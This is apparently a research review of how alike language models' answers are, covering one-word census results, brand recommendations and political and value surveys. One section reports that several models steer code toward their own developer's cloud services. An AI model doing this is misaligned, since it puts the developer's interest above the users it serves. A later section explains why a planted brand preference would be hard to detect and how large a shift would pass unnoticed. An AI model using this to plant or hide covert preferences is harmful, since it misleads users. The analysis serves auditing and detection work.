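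Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter null model based on pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find such pairs among the shared answers, they used a program to group the embeddings for 50 requests and took pairs from different groups. For 15 requests, they used a language model to label the main idea of each answer and took pairs with different labels.

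| | Median similarity | Pairs above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different groups of embeddings | 0.72 | 32% |
| Different ideas according to the labels | 0.70 | 20% |

Two answers can therefore have a similarity above 0.8 without sharing an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair does not, the first pair has the higher similarity only about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

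Jiang and colleagues reported that 61% of answer pairs had a similarity above 0.8, two to three times the share among pairs with different ideas, so some of the effect remains. But these pairs were repeated answers from the same model, so they are better evidence that models repeat themselves than that they agree with each other. The lowest average similarity between different models was 0.71, about the median for pairs with different ideas.

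The stricter baseline may also be too strict because all of its answers came from language models. If models share a style that makes their texts look alike, the baseline includes that style, and a comparison with it would miss the similarity. Only human answers to the same requests could settle this. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, so models that do so may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for three requests but discarded the results because they suspected that language models had written most of them. They conclude that the published evidence does not show whether the "Artificial Hivemind" is real.

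### One-word answers from 105 models

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for one-word answers and compared them without embeddings. Of its 96 prompts, 95 asked for an example of a category, from cheeses to philosophers, in the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." The other asked the model to "Pick a word." Parikh put each prompt eight times to models from more than 20 developers, each time in a new conversation. Two answers counted as the same only if the words matched, apart from plurals and spelling variants.

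| Prompt | Modal answer | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | serendipity | 46% |
| Name a virtue | honesty | 23% |

The modal answer is the most common answer across all the models. It made up at least 80% of the answers in 28 of the 96 categories, and its median share was 58%. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers in its category, so two answers drawn at random from that category would both be "oak" about 90% of the time (0.95 × 0.95). In a category with the median share, both would be the modal answer about a third of the time.

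The prompt "Pick a word" allows almost any English word. The models produced 122 different words in 816 answers, but 372 of the answers were "serendipity". The next most common, "apple", appeared 44 times.

The 87 models from major American, Chinese and business-focused developers agreed slightly more than the full set did, so small or unusual models were not responsible for the agreement. These 87 chose "serendipity" 49% of the time, while the other 18, mostly small open models or models tuned to play characters, chose it 28% of the time. The two groups had the same most common answer in 82 categories.

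Requiring one-word answers had little effect in the categories with a strong favourite. When Parikh dropped the requirement and took the first answer in each reply, "oak" still made up 95% of the answers. Names were an exception. With the requirement, 59% of the painters named were Picasso, but without it the most common answer was Vincent van Gogh, whose name is hard to fit into one word.

When models did not give the most common answer, they usually gave the same alternative. Nikola Tesla made up 95% of the answers to "Name an inventor" other than Thomas Edison. Mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot. A user who rejects the first suggestion and tries another chatbot may therefore get the same second suggestion as many other users.

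### Why these words?

Models agree more than word frequency alone would suggest. Parikh tested the simplest explanation for the agreement, that models repeat the words they have seen most often, using a list of how frequently English words appear in several large collections of text. In each category, the candidates were all the answers that any model had given. If models chose among these in proportion to their frequency, the modal answer would take 12% of the answers on average, but it took 63%.

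Word frequency does not reliably predict the most common answer either. In only 14 of the 96 categories was the most common answer also the candidate used most often in English. "Potato" is about three times as common in English as "carrot", but models named it in only 4 of 828 vegetable answers and named "carrot" in 92%. "Serendipity" ranked 113th in frequency among the 122 words that models picked. Within a category, though, more frequent words tended to receive somewhat more answers, with an average correlation of 0.30.

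Training data could still be the source of the shared answers. The frequency test counts every use of a word, including "potato" in the many recipes that never call it a vegetable. The relevant text may be narrower, such as sentences that give the oak as an example of a tree. The test therefore shows that a name can become the shared answer without being the most mentioned in its category, but it doesn't show why.

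Post-training also affects how often models give the same answer. In open training runs, supervised fine-tuning moved models furthest towards the shared answers, as discussed below in the study of training stages.

Jiang and colleagues examined another possible influence, the programs that score answers during training. They collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with scores from judge models and from reward models, which give each answer a number that training tries to raise. The scores matched human ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. A program that consistently scores one of several equally good answers higher would teach models to favour that answer. Part of this weaker match is expected, because correlations tend to weaken when the answers differ less in quality. The experiment did not train any models on these scores,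 so it shows only a possible cause.

### A comparison with people

For 20 of the categories, Parikh could compare the models with American university students. Around 2004, psychologists had asked the students to list examples of each category and recorded how often each example came first.

| | Models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of the most common answer | 69% | 36% |
| Oak, as a tree | 95% | 31% |
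| Orange, as a fruit | 0.4% | 14% |
| Tomato, as a vegetable | 0.2% | 11% |

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. One exception was occupations, where the difference was tiny. The other was countries, because 66% of the students named the United States, where they lived. The models named it twice in 820 answers and mostly named Japan, France and Canada.

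These averages combine agreement between models with each model's tendency to repeat itself, because each model answered eight times and each student counted once. Parikh therefore repeated the comparison with one vote per model, its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer received 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students'. The spread of the models' votes was equivalent to 2.2 equally popular answers per category, compared with 8.9 for the students. This is direct evidence that the models agree with one another.

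Of the models' votes for favourites, 92% went to an answer that at least one student also gave. But the models and the students had the same top answer in only 5 of the 14 categories.

The conditions differed, because the students wrote lists and the models were asked for only one word. Wording also affected the results. Diamond made up 30% of the answers when Parikh asked for "a gemstone", but 88% with the psychologists' phrase, "a precious stone". Parikh therefore used the psychologists' wording in the six categories where the two wordings differed, with a smaller set of 44 models. The students were also a narrow group. A broader sample of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap between people and models.

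The comparison provides a human baseline for single words, which Schaeffer and colleagues found missing for longer texts. It does not answer their question, because a model that always names an oak when asked for a tree could still write varied stories about trees.

### Scoring each model

Parikh gave every model a score for how far its answers depart from everyone else's. The measure is surprisal, a standard quantity in information theory that is high for improbable events. For an answer a,

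surprisal(a) = −log₂ [(count of a among the other models' answers + 1) / (N + V)]

Here N is the number of answers the other models gave in that category, and V is the number of different answers across all models, including the one being scored. Adding 1 to each count keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. The score is in bits, and each additional bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models.

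Suppose the other models were asked to name a cheese and answered cheddar 15 times, gouda 7 times and brie 6 times, so N is 28. The model being scored answered cheddar 4 times, gouda 2 times and feta 2 times. There are four different cheeses in all, so V is 4 and N + V is 32.

| Answer | Share after adding 1 | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheddar | 16/32 | 1 bit |
| Gouda | 8/32 | 2 bits |
| Feta | 1/32 | 5 bits |

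The model's eight answers average (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 5) / 8 = 2.25 bits. Parikh averaged over all of a model's answers in all categories.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. The other models would give a typical Opus 4.5 answer about one time in 2 and a typical Phi-4 answer about one time in 39. 32% of Phi-4's answers were unique to it, although some of these were mistakes, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

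| Group | Number of models | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American developers | 53 | 1.54 |
| Business-focused developers | 7 | 1.56 |
| Chinese developers | 27 | 1.59 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
| Models tuned for characters or by online communities | 6 | 2.50 |

The American and Chinese groups have almost the same score, so choosing a chatbot from another country adds little variety on these prompts, at least in English, the only language tested.

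A model's score depends on which other models are in the comparison, but the ranking barely changed when Parikh removed each model's own relatives. With reasoning switched off, 25 models that allow this had an average surprisal of 2.10, compared with 1.54 at their usual settings. Reasoning before answering made 22 of them more conventional.

### Models that go their own way

A model can score highly because its most probable answers are unusual or because it varies its answers widely. To separate the two, Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, at which a model should always choose its most probable token. WizardLM-2 fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest score in that test. Its most probable answers were the same as other models', and it had differed only because it sampled less likely answers more often. Phi-4 fell too, but still ranked first at 3.32. The test was uninformative for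 47 of the 105 models, including all the Claude models, because changing the temperature did not reduce the variation in their answers.

Claude Fable 5 had unusual favourites. It named gouda as a cheese and mango as a fruit in all eight attempts, and scored 1.76 bits, compared with 1.19 for Claude Sonnet 5. Among models that did not answer "apple", mango made up 77% of the fruit answers. A model that consistently differs from the majority may therefore still give the same answers as other models in the minority.

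DeepSeek's models show how much a developer's choices after pretraining can matter. DeepSeek built V3-0324 and V3.2 on the same base model, but V3.2 went through further training and a new method of reinforcement learning. V3-0324 scored 1.61 bits and V3.2 scored 3.23, the third-highest score of all. Their favourite answers differed in 40 of the 96 categories. At temperature 0, V3.2 scored 2.03, so much of its difference came from wider sampling rather than from new favourites.

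Parikh also checked whether particular models shared unusual answers. Two models that tend to give uncommon answers will sometimes give the same one by coincidence, and this is more likely if their answers are similarly uncommon. After accounting for how often each model gave uncommon answers and how uncommon they were, Parikh found no unusually similar pair among the 5,460 possible ones. But each pair shares so few rare answers that this test could easily miss a real connection.

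The result was clearer for whole families of models. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, while about 43 would be expected from the models' general habits. So models from the same developer share some unusual answers, in addition to the answers that nearly all models give.

### Changes from one release to the next

Parikh's panel covers five years of releases, and in several families the newer models are more conventional.

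| Family | Earlier model | Surprisal | Later model | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.06 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.24 |
| Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.13 |
| Grok | Grok 4.20 | 1.82 | Grok 4.7 | 1.20 |
| Qwen | Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.98 | Qwen 3.8 2.4T | 1.20 |

Claude models' scores also fell at first, from 2.29 bits for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5. Some later models moved away from the consensus, with Opus 5 at 1.67 and Sonnet 5.5 at 1.98. Others stayed close to it, including Opus 5.5 at 1.35. DeepSeek's scores rose and fell without a clear trend.

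Across these six families, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, but this figure mixes small, fast models with large ones. When Parikh compared only models of similar size, the correlation shrank to −0.12, which could easily be chance. The census therefore shows surprisal declining in several families but no general trend.

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) used embeddings in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* and did find a general trend. They tested 68 models released by 12 providers between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat requests once and took the Alternate Uses Task, a psychological test that asks for original uses of ordinary objects, such as a shoe or a hammer.

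The researchers divided the release dates into nine periods and compared only models from different providers that came out in the same period. They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first period to below 0.40 in the last. On the Infinity-Chat requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that providers with many models were not driving the result, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time choosing one model per provider in each period, and the distance declined in every repetition.

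The direction is therefore clear on this measure, but its meaning is less clear. Patel and colleagues turned each model's whole list of uses for an object into one embedding. If newer models write lists of similar length and layout, the embeddings could be more alike even when the ideas are as varied as before. Schaeffer and colleagues identified the same problem, and Patel and colleagues did not control for answer length. Parikh's exact matching avoids this problem but covers only single words, so the two results do not contradict each other.

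### Asking for something unusual

If the shared answers are only defaults, users might avoid them by asking for something less obvious. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five new wordings of their request for metaphors. In one, they told the model to act as a poet known for startling images, and in another, they told it to avoid whatever most language models would write. Under the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that had a clear main idea. The share of answers without a clear main idea rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%, and the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. The researchers did not measure the quality of the new metaphors.

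Parikh found a similar limit with fruit. An earlier panel of 44 models named only four different fruits when asked for a fruit, and 12 when asked for an unusual one. But 44% of the answers to the second request were durian and 34% were rambutan.

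## Brand recommendations from 102 models

In autumn 2026, Parikh asked 102 models about 42 kinds of brand, from soda to cloud providers. The models agreed on one brand when asked to name one, and often on a different brand when asked for advice. Most models in the census similarly moved from one shared answer to another when asked for an unusual fruit instead of any fruit, but answers about brands can also affect what people buy.

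### Naming and recommending

Parikh asked about each category in four ways. For running shoes, they were:

- **Name:** "Name a running shoe brand."
- **Choose:** "Choose a running shoe brand."
- **Recommend:** "Can you recommend a running shoe brand?"
- **Recommend, then pick:** the same request for a recommendation, followed by "Which one would you pick?"

The first three questions also included an instruction to reply with only the name. Each model answered these three eight times per category and the two-step question four times.

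| Question | How often a model gives the brand it usually names | Categories (out of 42) where the modal answer differs from the brand named |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 89% | 0 |
| Choose | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend | 57% | 16 |
| Recommend, then pick | 31% | 26 |

Models mostly name market leaders, but they mostly pick smaller brands with a specialist following, along with some premium and low-price brands.

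| Category | Named | Recommended | Picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running shoe | Nike | Brooks | Brooks |
| Browser | Chrome | Firefox | Firefox |
| Airline | Delta | Singapore Airlines | Singapore Airlines |
| Watch | Rolex | Seiko | Seiko |
| Search engine | Google | Google | DuckDuckGo |
| Supermarket | Walmart | Walmart | Aldi |
| Coffee brand | Starbucks | Lavazza | Stumptown |

The models' answers varied only a little when the question asked for advice, such as which running shoe is best, and less than they would if each model had its own view. On average, the most common brand in a category accounted for 76% of the answers when models were asked to name a brand and between 60% and 69% for the other three questions. At those rates, two answers drawn at random from the same category would match at least 58% of the time for naming (0.76 × 0.76) and at least 36% of the time for advice (0.60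 × 0.60).

When the models give advice, they usually list the market leader but pick another brand. In the two-step question, the brand a model usually names appeared in 83% of its lists of recommendations. When it appeared, it came first 60% of the time, but the model then picked it only 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random draw from the list.

Parikh found that, for each of the 12 developers with at least three models in the panel, the two-step question changed the most common brand in 55% to 74% of categories. Chance variation explains almost none of these changes. When Parikh split the naming answers into two halves, both halves had the same most common brand in all 42 categories.

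Exact wording matters more when models are asked to recommend a brand than when they are asked to name one. Dropping the instruction to give only a name changed the most common brand in 31% of categories for "Recommend" and 7% for "Name". Two rewordings of the recommendation question, tested on 14 models, left the most common brand unchanged in at least 34 of 39 categories. The two-step question produced no clear pick in 17% of replies. Parikh did not ask people the brand questions, so it is unknown whether people would agree less than the models.

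### When developers favour their own products

Models agree less about which AI assistant to recommend. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. Claude was the panel's most common pick in this category partly because Anthropic's models chose it so often.

Parikh found no such favouritism for other products. Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other developers' models did. But Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, found it in the code that models write. They gave models 20 programming tasks that need an outside service, such as file storage or translation, for which several cloud companies offer comparable products. They compared how often a model used its own company's services with how often three models from companies without a stake used them.

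Six of the ten models with a stake in the choice significantly favoured their own side. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, choosing Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often than the comparison models. Its gap grew to 39.2 points when models worked as agents and built a program of ten files. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Google less often than the comparison models in single answers, but 16.3 points more often as an agent. A few short questions about consumer brands can therefore miss a bias that appears in longer work. This kind of bias also makes recommendations from different developers' models less alike.

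Preferences also differ by the developer's country. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions to Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek models. The American models, Gemini and GPT, clearly favoured American brands and culture, while the Chinese DeepSeek models were more balanced.

### Agreement in five industries

Parikh did not compare the agreement with a null model. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026) made that comparison for business and consumer services. Żatuchin asked three systems 250 questions about consulting, financial technology, online shopping, health technology and business software, five times each. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered without searching the web, while Perplexity's sonar-pro searched it every time. Żatuchin selected ten brands for each industry, and a system's top brand for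 a question was the one of those ten that appeared in most of its answers.

All three systems had the same top brand for 57.2% of the questions in February 2026. When Żatuchin repeated the exercise in September, the figure was 60.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The null model assumes that each system picks from its usual favourites in an industry regardless of the question. To simulate this, Żatuchin replaced each system's top brand for a question with one drawn at random from all its top brands in that industry, and repeated this 2,000 times. The three systems then agreed on only 5.9% of questions.

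Much of the gap between 5.9% and 57.2% may come from questions with an obvious answer. Suppose an industry has ten brands, each clearly the best fit for a tenth of the questions. Three independent, competent systems would agree every time, but the null model would predict agreement on only 1% of questions (10 × 0.1³). The comparison therefore shows that the systems respond to the question in similar ways, but not that they agree more than independent experts would.

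In 49 of the questions, the user named particular companies and asked the system to compare them. Agreement was still 56.0% when all 50 comparison questions were excluded, compared with 7.9% under the null model.

The two systems that answered from memory had the same top brand for 74% of questions, while each agreed with Perplexity on only 64%. Before analysing the brands in the September answers, Żatuchin predicted in writing that these two would agree most, and the prediction held again. This fits the idea that similar training text gives models similar memories. But Perplexity differs from the other two in more than its use of search, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

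Corrections to an earlier version of the study raised the measured agreement from 41.6% to 57.2%. The earlier version had counted the accounting firm EY whenever those two letters appeared, including inside "they" and "key", and fixing this reduced EY's count from 2,912 answers to 437. The choice of brands also limits the result. In 19 questions, none of the selected brands appeared in even half of the answers, and in 18 of these the company recommended most often was outside the selection. Żatuchin is affiliated with Rankfor.AI, which develops tools for tracking brands in AI answers, and states that the company had no influence on the study.

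### How far detail about the user spreads the answers

Shoppers often explain what they need. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared bare and detailed requests in five product categories, using two models each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without web search. A bare request gave only the category and asked for up to five brands, and each model answered it 40 times.

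The models sometimes agreed completely on bare requests. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared in all 240 lists for cordless drills. Each list could hold only five brands, so all six models named the same five every time, though not always in the same order. Malthouse and colleagues report a similar result for cat food and cruises, but the cruise lists cannot all have named the same five companies, because a sixth, Disney Cruise Line, also has a small score.

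When the request didn't describe the user, no model recommended a Craftsman drill or an L.L.Bean hiking jacket, though both are large, established brands. The researchers then wrote descriptions of 20 users for each category, such as someone who watches YouTube tutorials and builds things at weekends, and sent each description to every model twice.

| Request | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
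|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0% | 0% |
| Detailed description of the user | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Wording from the brand's own marketing | 81.3% | 88.5% |

Every drill list that includes Craftsman must leave out at least one of the usual five brands, so details about the user changed at least 35% of the drill lists. The effect was small for L.L.Bean. The last row shows that the models had learned to associate both brands with their intended customers, but ordinary descriptions of those customers rarely led them to list L.L.Bean.

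These figures measure how much answers vary between users. They don't show whether models from different developers still agree on the same detailed request, and Malthouse and colleagues give no overall figure for this agreement. If all six models add Craftsman for the same weekend builder, users with different needs get more varied advice, but that builder still can't get a second opinion by asking another chatbot.

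Models disagree more when they can see product listings. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built an imitation online shop and had models buy one of eight products, shown in random positions with prices and ratings. Claude Sonnet 4 bought one particular Fitbit 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it only about 25% of the time. All three favoured products in the top row of the page, but GPT-4.1 favoured the left-hand column and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the two middle columns.

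### A known brand among invented ones

*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) tested how much a brand name alone affects models' recommendations. Models chose among ten skincare products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients, one from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and nine from invented brands. If the name had no effect, they would pick the real brand about 10% of the time. They picked it in all 670 trials, across GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash, in English and Chinese.

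The advantage is often easy to overcome. When compared with a single rival, an invented brand won about 5% of the time if their specifications were identical, but 64% of the time if its rating was 0.1 stars higher. Chu and Hou estimate that a lead of 0.075 stars is enough to give it even odds.

That estimate averages over models that behave very differently. With the 0.1-star lead, the invented brand won 92% of the time with GPT-4o-mini, 83% with Gemini and 22% with Claude. Larger rating leads never raised its share with Claude above about 43%, so Claude had no such threshold within the range tested. All three models agree perfectly when the name is the only difference, but not when they have to weigh the name against something else.

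Advertising language can substitute for a real advantage. When Chu and Hou added claims of clinical evidence to an invented brand's description and left the specifications identical, the brand won 73% of the time. Claims about limited stock worked only 12% of the time.

The design makes agreement easy, because each set of ten contained only one brand that any model could recognise. Chu and Hou had also checked beforehand that the models recommended these brands, and in English each one appeared in every top-five list. The experiment therefore shows how models choose between a favourite and unknown brands, but not how they choose between well-known brands such as Nike and Brooks.

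Web search does not necessarily remove the advantage of known brands. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) reports that generative search engines, which write answers from web pages they retrieve, rank the same page lower under an invented brand name than under the real one. It also reports that rewriting the pages in a style meant to raise their ranking did not close the gap.

### Quality, reputation or a style of advice

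Models might agree on Brooks because Brooks makes better running shoes. None of these studies tested the products, so they cannot rule this out. However, quality cannot be the whole explanation, because the favored brand can change when a request for advice is reworded. In 16 of the 26 categories where the picked brand differs from the named one, it also differs from the recommended one. For example, "Can you recommend a coffee brand?" and "Which one would you pick?" both ask for advice, but one gets Lavazza and the other gets Stumptown.

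Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, show how hard it is to measure quality directly. They argue that good advice must meet the user's firm requirements, rest on accurate facts about the product and reasonably balance the user's other wishes. They checked 3,129 car recommendations against requests for a particular drivetrain or transmission. They confirmed that 356 met the requirement and 34 did not, but could not clearly classify the other 2,739.

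The models' suggestions for cars, laptops and headphones matched a product mentioned in online replies to the same request only 15% to 27% of the time. But agreement with people is a poor measure of whether a suggestion is good because, as Hallak and colleagues point out, several products may suit a request, and the people who replied may have given bad advice. By the same reasoning, agreement among models is not evidence that they are right.

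There is more evidence that the recommendations reflect brands' reputations in the training text. In the data from Malthouse and colleagues, models tended to recommend brands more prominently if people searched for them more on Google, with a correlation of 0.63. Advertising spending explained little more once the researchers accounted for searches and online discussion. But popular interest may result from good products, and the study did not change what the models had read. The experiment by Chu and Hou holds the product's specifications constant, so it separates the effect of the brand name from that of the listing, but it does not distinguish how often a name appears in training text from what that text says about the brand.

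*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight models from four developers favoured films that critics admire, and that the films' public visibility did not explain this. Larger models showed a stronger preference. The pattern resembles the move from Nike to Brooks, in which models pass over the best-known option for one that enthusiasts respect.

Parikh suspects that models learn a general style of advice, which favours independent, specialist or good-value brands whatever the product. In open training runs, the recommended brand changed mainly during DPO, which used data that contained almost no brands. Comparing answers to the four ways of asking can distinguish this style from a preference for famous brands, since models often don't recommend the most famous one, but it can't distinguish the style from the effect of brand reputation. People who write about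 running shoes may also mention Nike as an example and recommend Brooks, and a model could learn both habits from the same web pages.

### Why a planted brand could be hard to see

These figures show how much agreement an investigator should expect without tampering, and therefore which planted preferences would be noticeable. Suppose a brand already receives 65% of a panel's recommendations, and planted text raises this to 70%. In a panel like Parikh's, with 816 answers per question, about 571 answers would name the brand instead of 530. This increase would not stand out without an earlier measurement of the same models. Removing the instruction to reply with only a name changes the leading brand in nearly a third of categories, so ordinary differences in wording can easily hide a shift of this size.

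If the text instead raised an obscure brand from 0% to 5%, about 41 answers would name a company that had never appeared before. If many models had shifted, the brand would stand out even without an earlier measurement. It would be easier to miss in a single model, where eight answers would include it at least once only 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). Eight answers would be useless for detecting the rise from 65% to 70%, because chance alone typically moves a share measured from so few answers by about 17 percentage points.

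A small shift matters most when two brands are nearly level. If one has 42% of recommendations and its rival has 39%, moving two percentage points from the first to the second reverses their order. This would look like the ordinary changes of favourite that happen when developers update their models. Allouah and colleagues found that replacing a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release substantially changed which products the model bought.

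If models recommend an unexpected brand, that is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that someone planted the preference. Stumptown and Sierra Nevada are far smaller than Starbucks and Heineken, yet they are the most common picks for coffee and beer, and there is no evidence that anyone planted these preferences. A planted preference for another respected specialist brand would look the same.

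## Opinions and values across developers

Questions about politics and values have no answer key and, as with brands, rewording a question can change the answer. A new difficulty is that models often decline to answer. In *LLM-GLOBE* (2024), ChatGPT answered "What are your values?" with "I don't have personal values or beliefs", which the researchers describe as a predefined response. Researchers therefore measure a model's leanings indirectly, and their choice of method affects how much agreement they find between models.

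### Three ways to ask

The simplest method is to ask models the same survey questions as people. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues did this with American opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). According to Barmettler's *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), they found that training on human feedback moved models' opinions towards those of liberal people with higher incomes.

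Survey answers are sensitive to wording. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, asked ten models about their values with five versions of each prompt. The scores typically varied by 9.3% of their average on a standard questionnaire, but by only 2.5% when models chose what to do in a described situation. Refusals distort surveys too. Barmettler gave a Swiss political questionnaire to 72 models and dropped four that refused more than a quarter of the questions. Barmettler scored any answer still missing as the midpoint of the scale, so two models that refused the same question counted as agreeing on it. The main result held whatever value Barmettler substituted.

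A forced-choice question offers two options and accepts only "A" or "B". It gets answers from models that would avoid an open question. But a model may favour whichever option comes first, so researchers ask about each pair in both orders. If they discard refusals, the results cover only the pairs the model was willing to judge.

Open-ended answers are closest to ordinary use, but another program usually classifies what each one claims or recommends, and it makes mistakes. Replies that hedge or give no specific answer may also be left out of the count, which makes the remaining answers look more unanimous.

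### Preferences between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used forced choices to test whether models' preferences become more alike as the models become more capable. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. From the choices, they estimated a utility for each event, a number that is higher for events the model prefers:

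P(model prefers x to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an event's average utility, and σ² is the variance of its utility from one answer to the next. Φ is the same function as in item response theory. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model prefers x 84% of the time.

Each model then had a list of 500 utilities, and the researchers compared the lists by cosine similarity, the measure described earlier for embeddings. The similarity rose substantially with the models' scores on MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. Among models with similar scores, utilities also varied less when the scores were higher.

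Part of this rise could come from more consistent answers, since the same study found that more capable models contradict themselves less often. If two models had identical preferences but random variation made up half of the variance in each one's measured utilities, those utilities would correlate at only 0.5. If random variation fell to a tenth, the correlation would rise to 0.9 with no change in preferences. The comparison also includes no people, so it can't show whether capable models agree more than people would.

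In a second test, Mazeika and colleagues measured the models' preferences among 150 American policy proposals. They plotted the models together with more than 30 politicians and party averages, and most models fell close together on the left. However, the researchers got the politicians' answers by telling Llama 3.3 70B to play each politician. If Llama exaggerated how far apart politicians are, the models would look more tightly clustered than they are.

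The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard* applies a similar method to well-known people, companies and countries. Models including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 choose, for example, which of two people they trust more or whose growing influence they would welcome. Each model judges every pair once in each order, and the dashboard converts its choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. A 400-point lead means the model would choose the higher-rated person ten times as often as the other.

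Parikh says the dashboard shows that models rank the world nearly identically. Phan, Mazeika and colleagues (2026), who built it, report "clear differences in who AIs favor". Both descriptions can be true, because each model can favour some people over others while all the models rank them in nearly the same order. The dashboard leaves out refusals, so if models mainly refuse contentious comparisons, their rankings will be based on easier ones and look more alike.

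### Politics in Switzerland

Barmettler's study is the broadest recent comparison by country. After exclusions, it covered 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel. The models answered 67 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage, and Barmettler compared their positions with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. All the models fell into a narrow region left of the parliament's centre. Neither the developer's country nor whether the model was openly available predicted its position.

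The answers ran from "no" (0) through "rather no" (25) and "rather yes" (75) to "yes" (100). Barmettler scored agreement as

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference / 100²)

Among 19 leading models, each from a different family, the average agreement between pairs was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between politicians of the same party. If both figures use this formula, they correspond to typical differences of about 28 and 34 points on the 100-point scale, so the models are somewhat more alike than party colleagues. A cautious style would also raise the score, because "rather yes" and "rather no" count as 75% agreement even though they are on opposite sides.

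Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using summaries from the official booklets in the country's four national languages. Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused to vote on 98% of the short German versions but only 13% when given the full text. The other eight voted as follows.

| Model | Developer's country | "Yes" votes in German | Same vote in all four languages |
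|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 48% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | United States | 50% | 94% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | China | 45% | 83% |
| Grok 4.20 | United States | 6% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 54% | 81% |
| Command A | Canada | 50% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 65% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | France | 17% | 50% |

Models that had given similar answers on the questionnaire voted differently on the referendums. Llama voted yes on 65% of the referendums and Grok on 6%, so the two must have disagreed on more than half of them. Grok and Mistral rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, so they seem to have favoured the status quo. The eight models' overall leaning also changed. On the questionnaire, they agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the Centre party, but on the referendums they agreed with the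 Centre party 22 points more.

The two tests differ in answer format as well as in how concrete the questions are, because the referendums allowed only yes or no. The models may also have memorized the referendum results. GPT-5.4's answers matched the Swiss majority's vote 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the majority for referendums held after a model's release, but there were few of these.

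### Where Chinese and Western models split

Direct questions about China divide models more clearly. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model except DeepSeek agreed that China does not respect minority rights. Only DeepSeek and France's Mistral supported China's construction of artificial islands. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were the only pair to take identical positions on every issue. Five models changed position on some of the issues that divided the models when the researchers reworded the question, so part of the disagreement reflects weakly held views.

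Some models also score the same policy differently depending on which government endorses it. *Geopolitical alignment* (2026) had four models score the same policies with endorsements from different governments. Claude Sonnet's scores averaged 72.0 with American or European endorsement, 54.5 with Chinese and 56.9 with Russian. GPT-5 and Gemini also gave clearly lower scores to policies that China or Russia endorsed. DeepSeek's scores barely varied with the endorser, at 85.2 for the United States and 84.8 for China.

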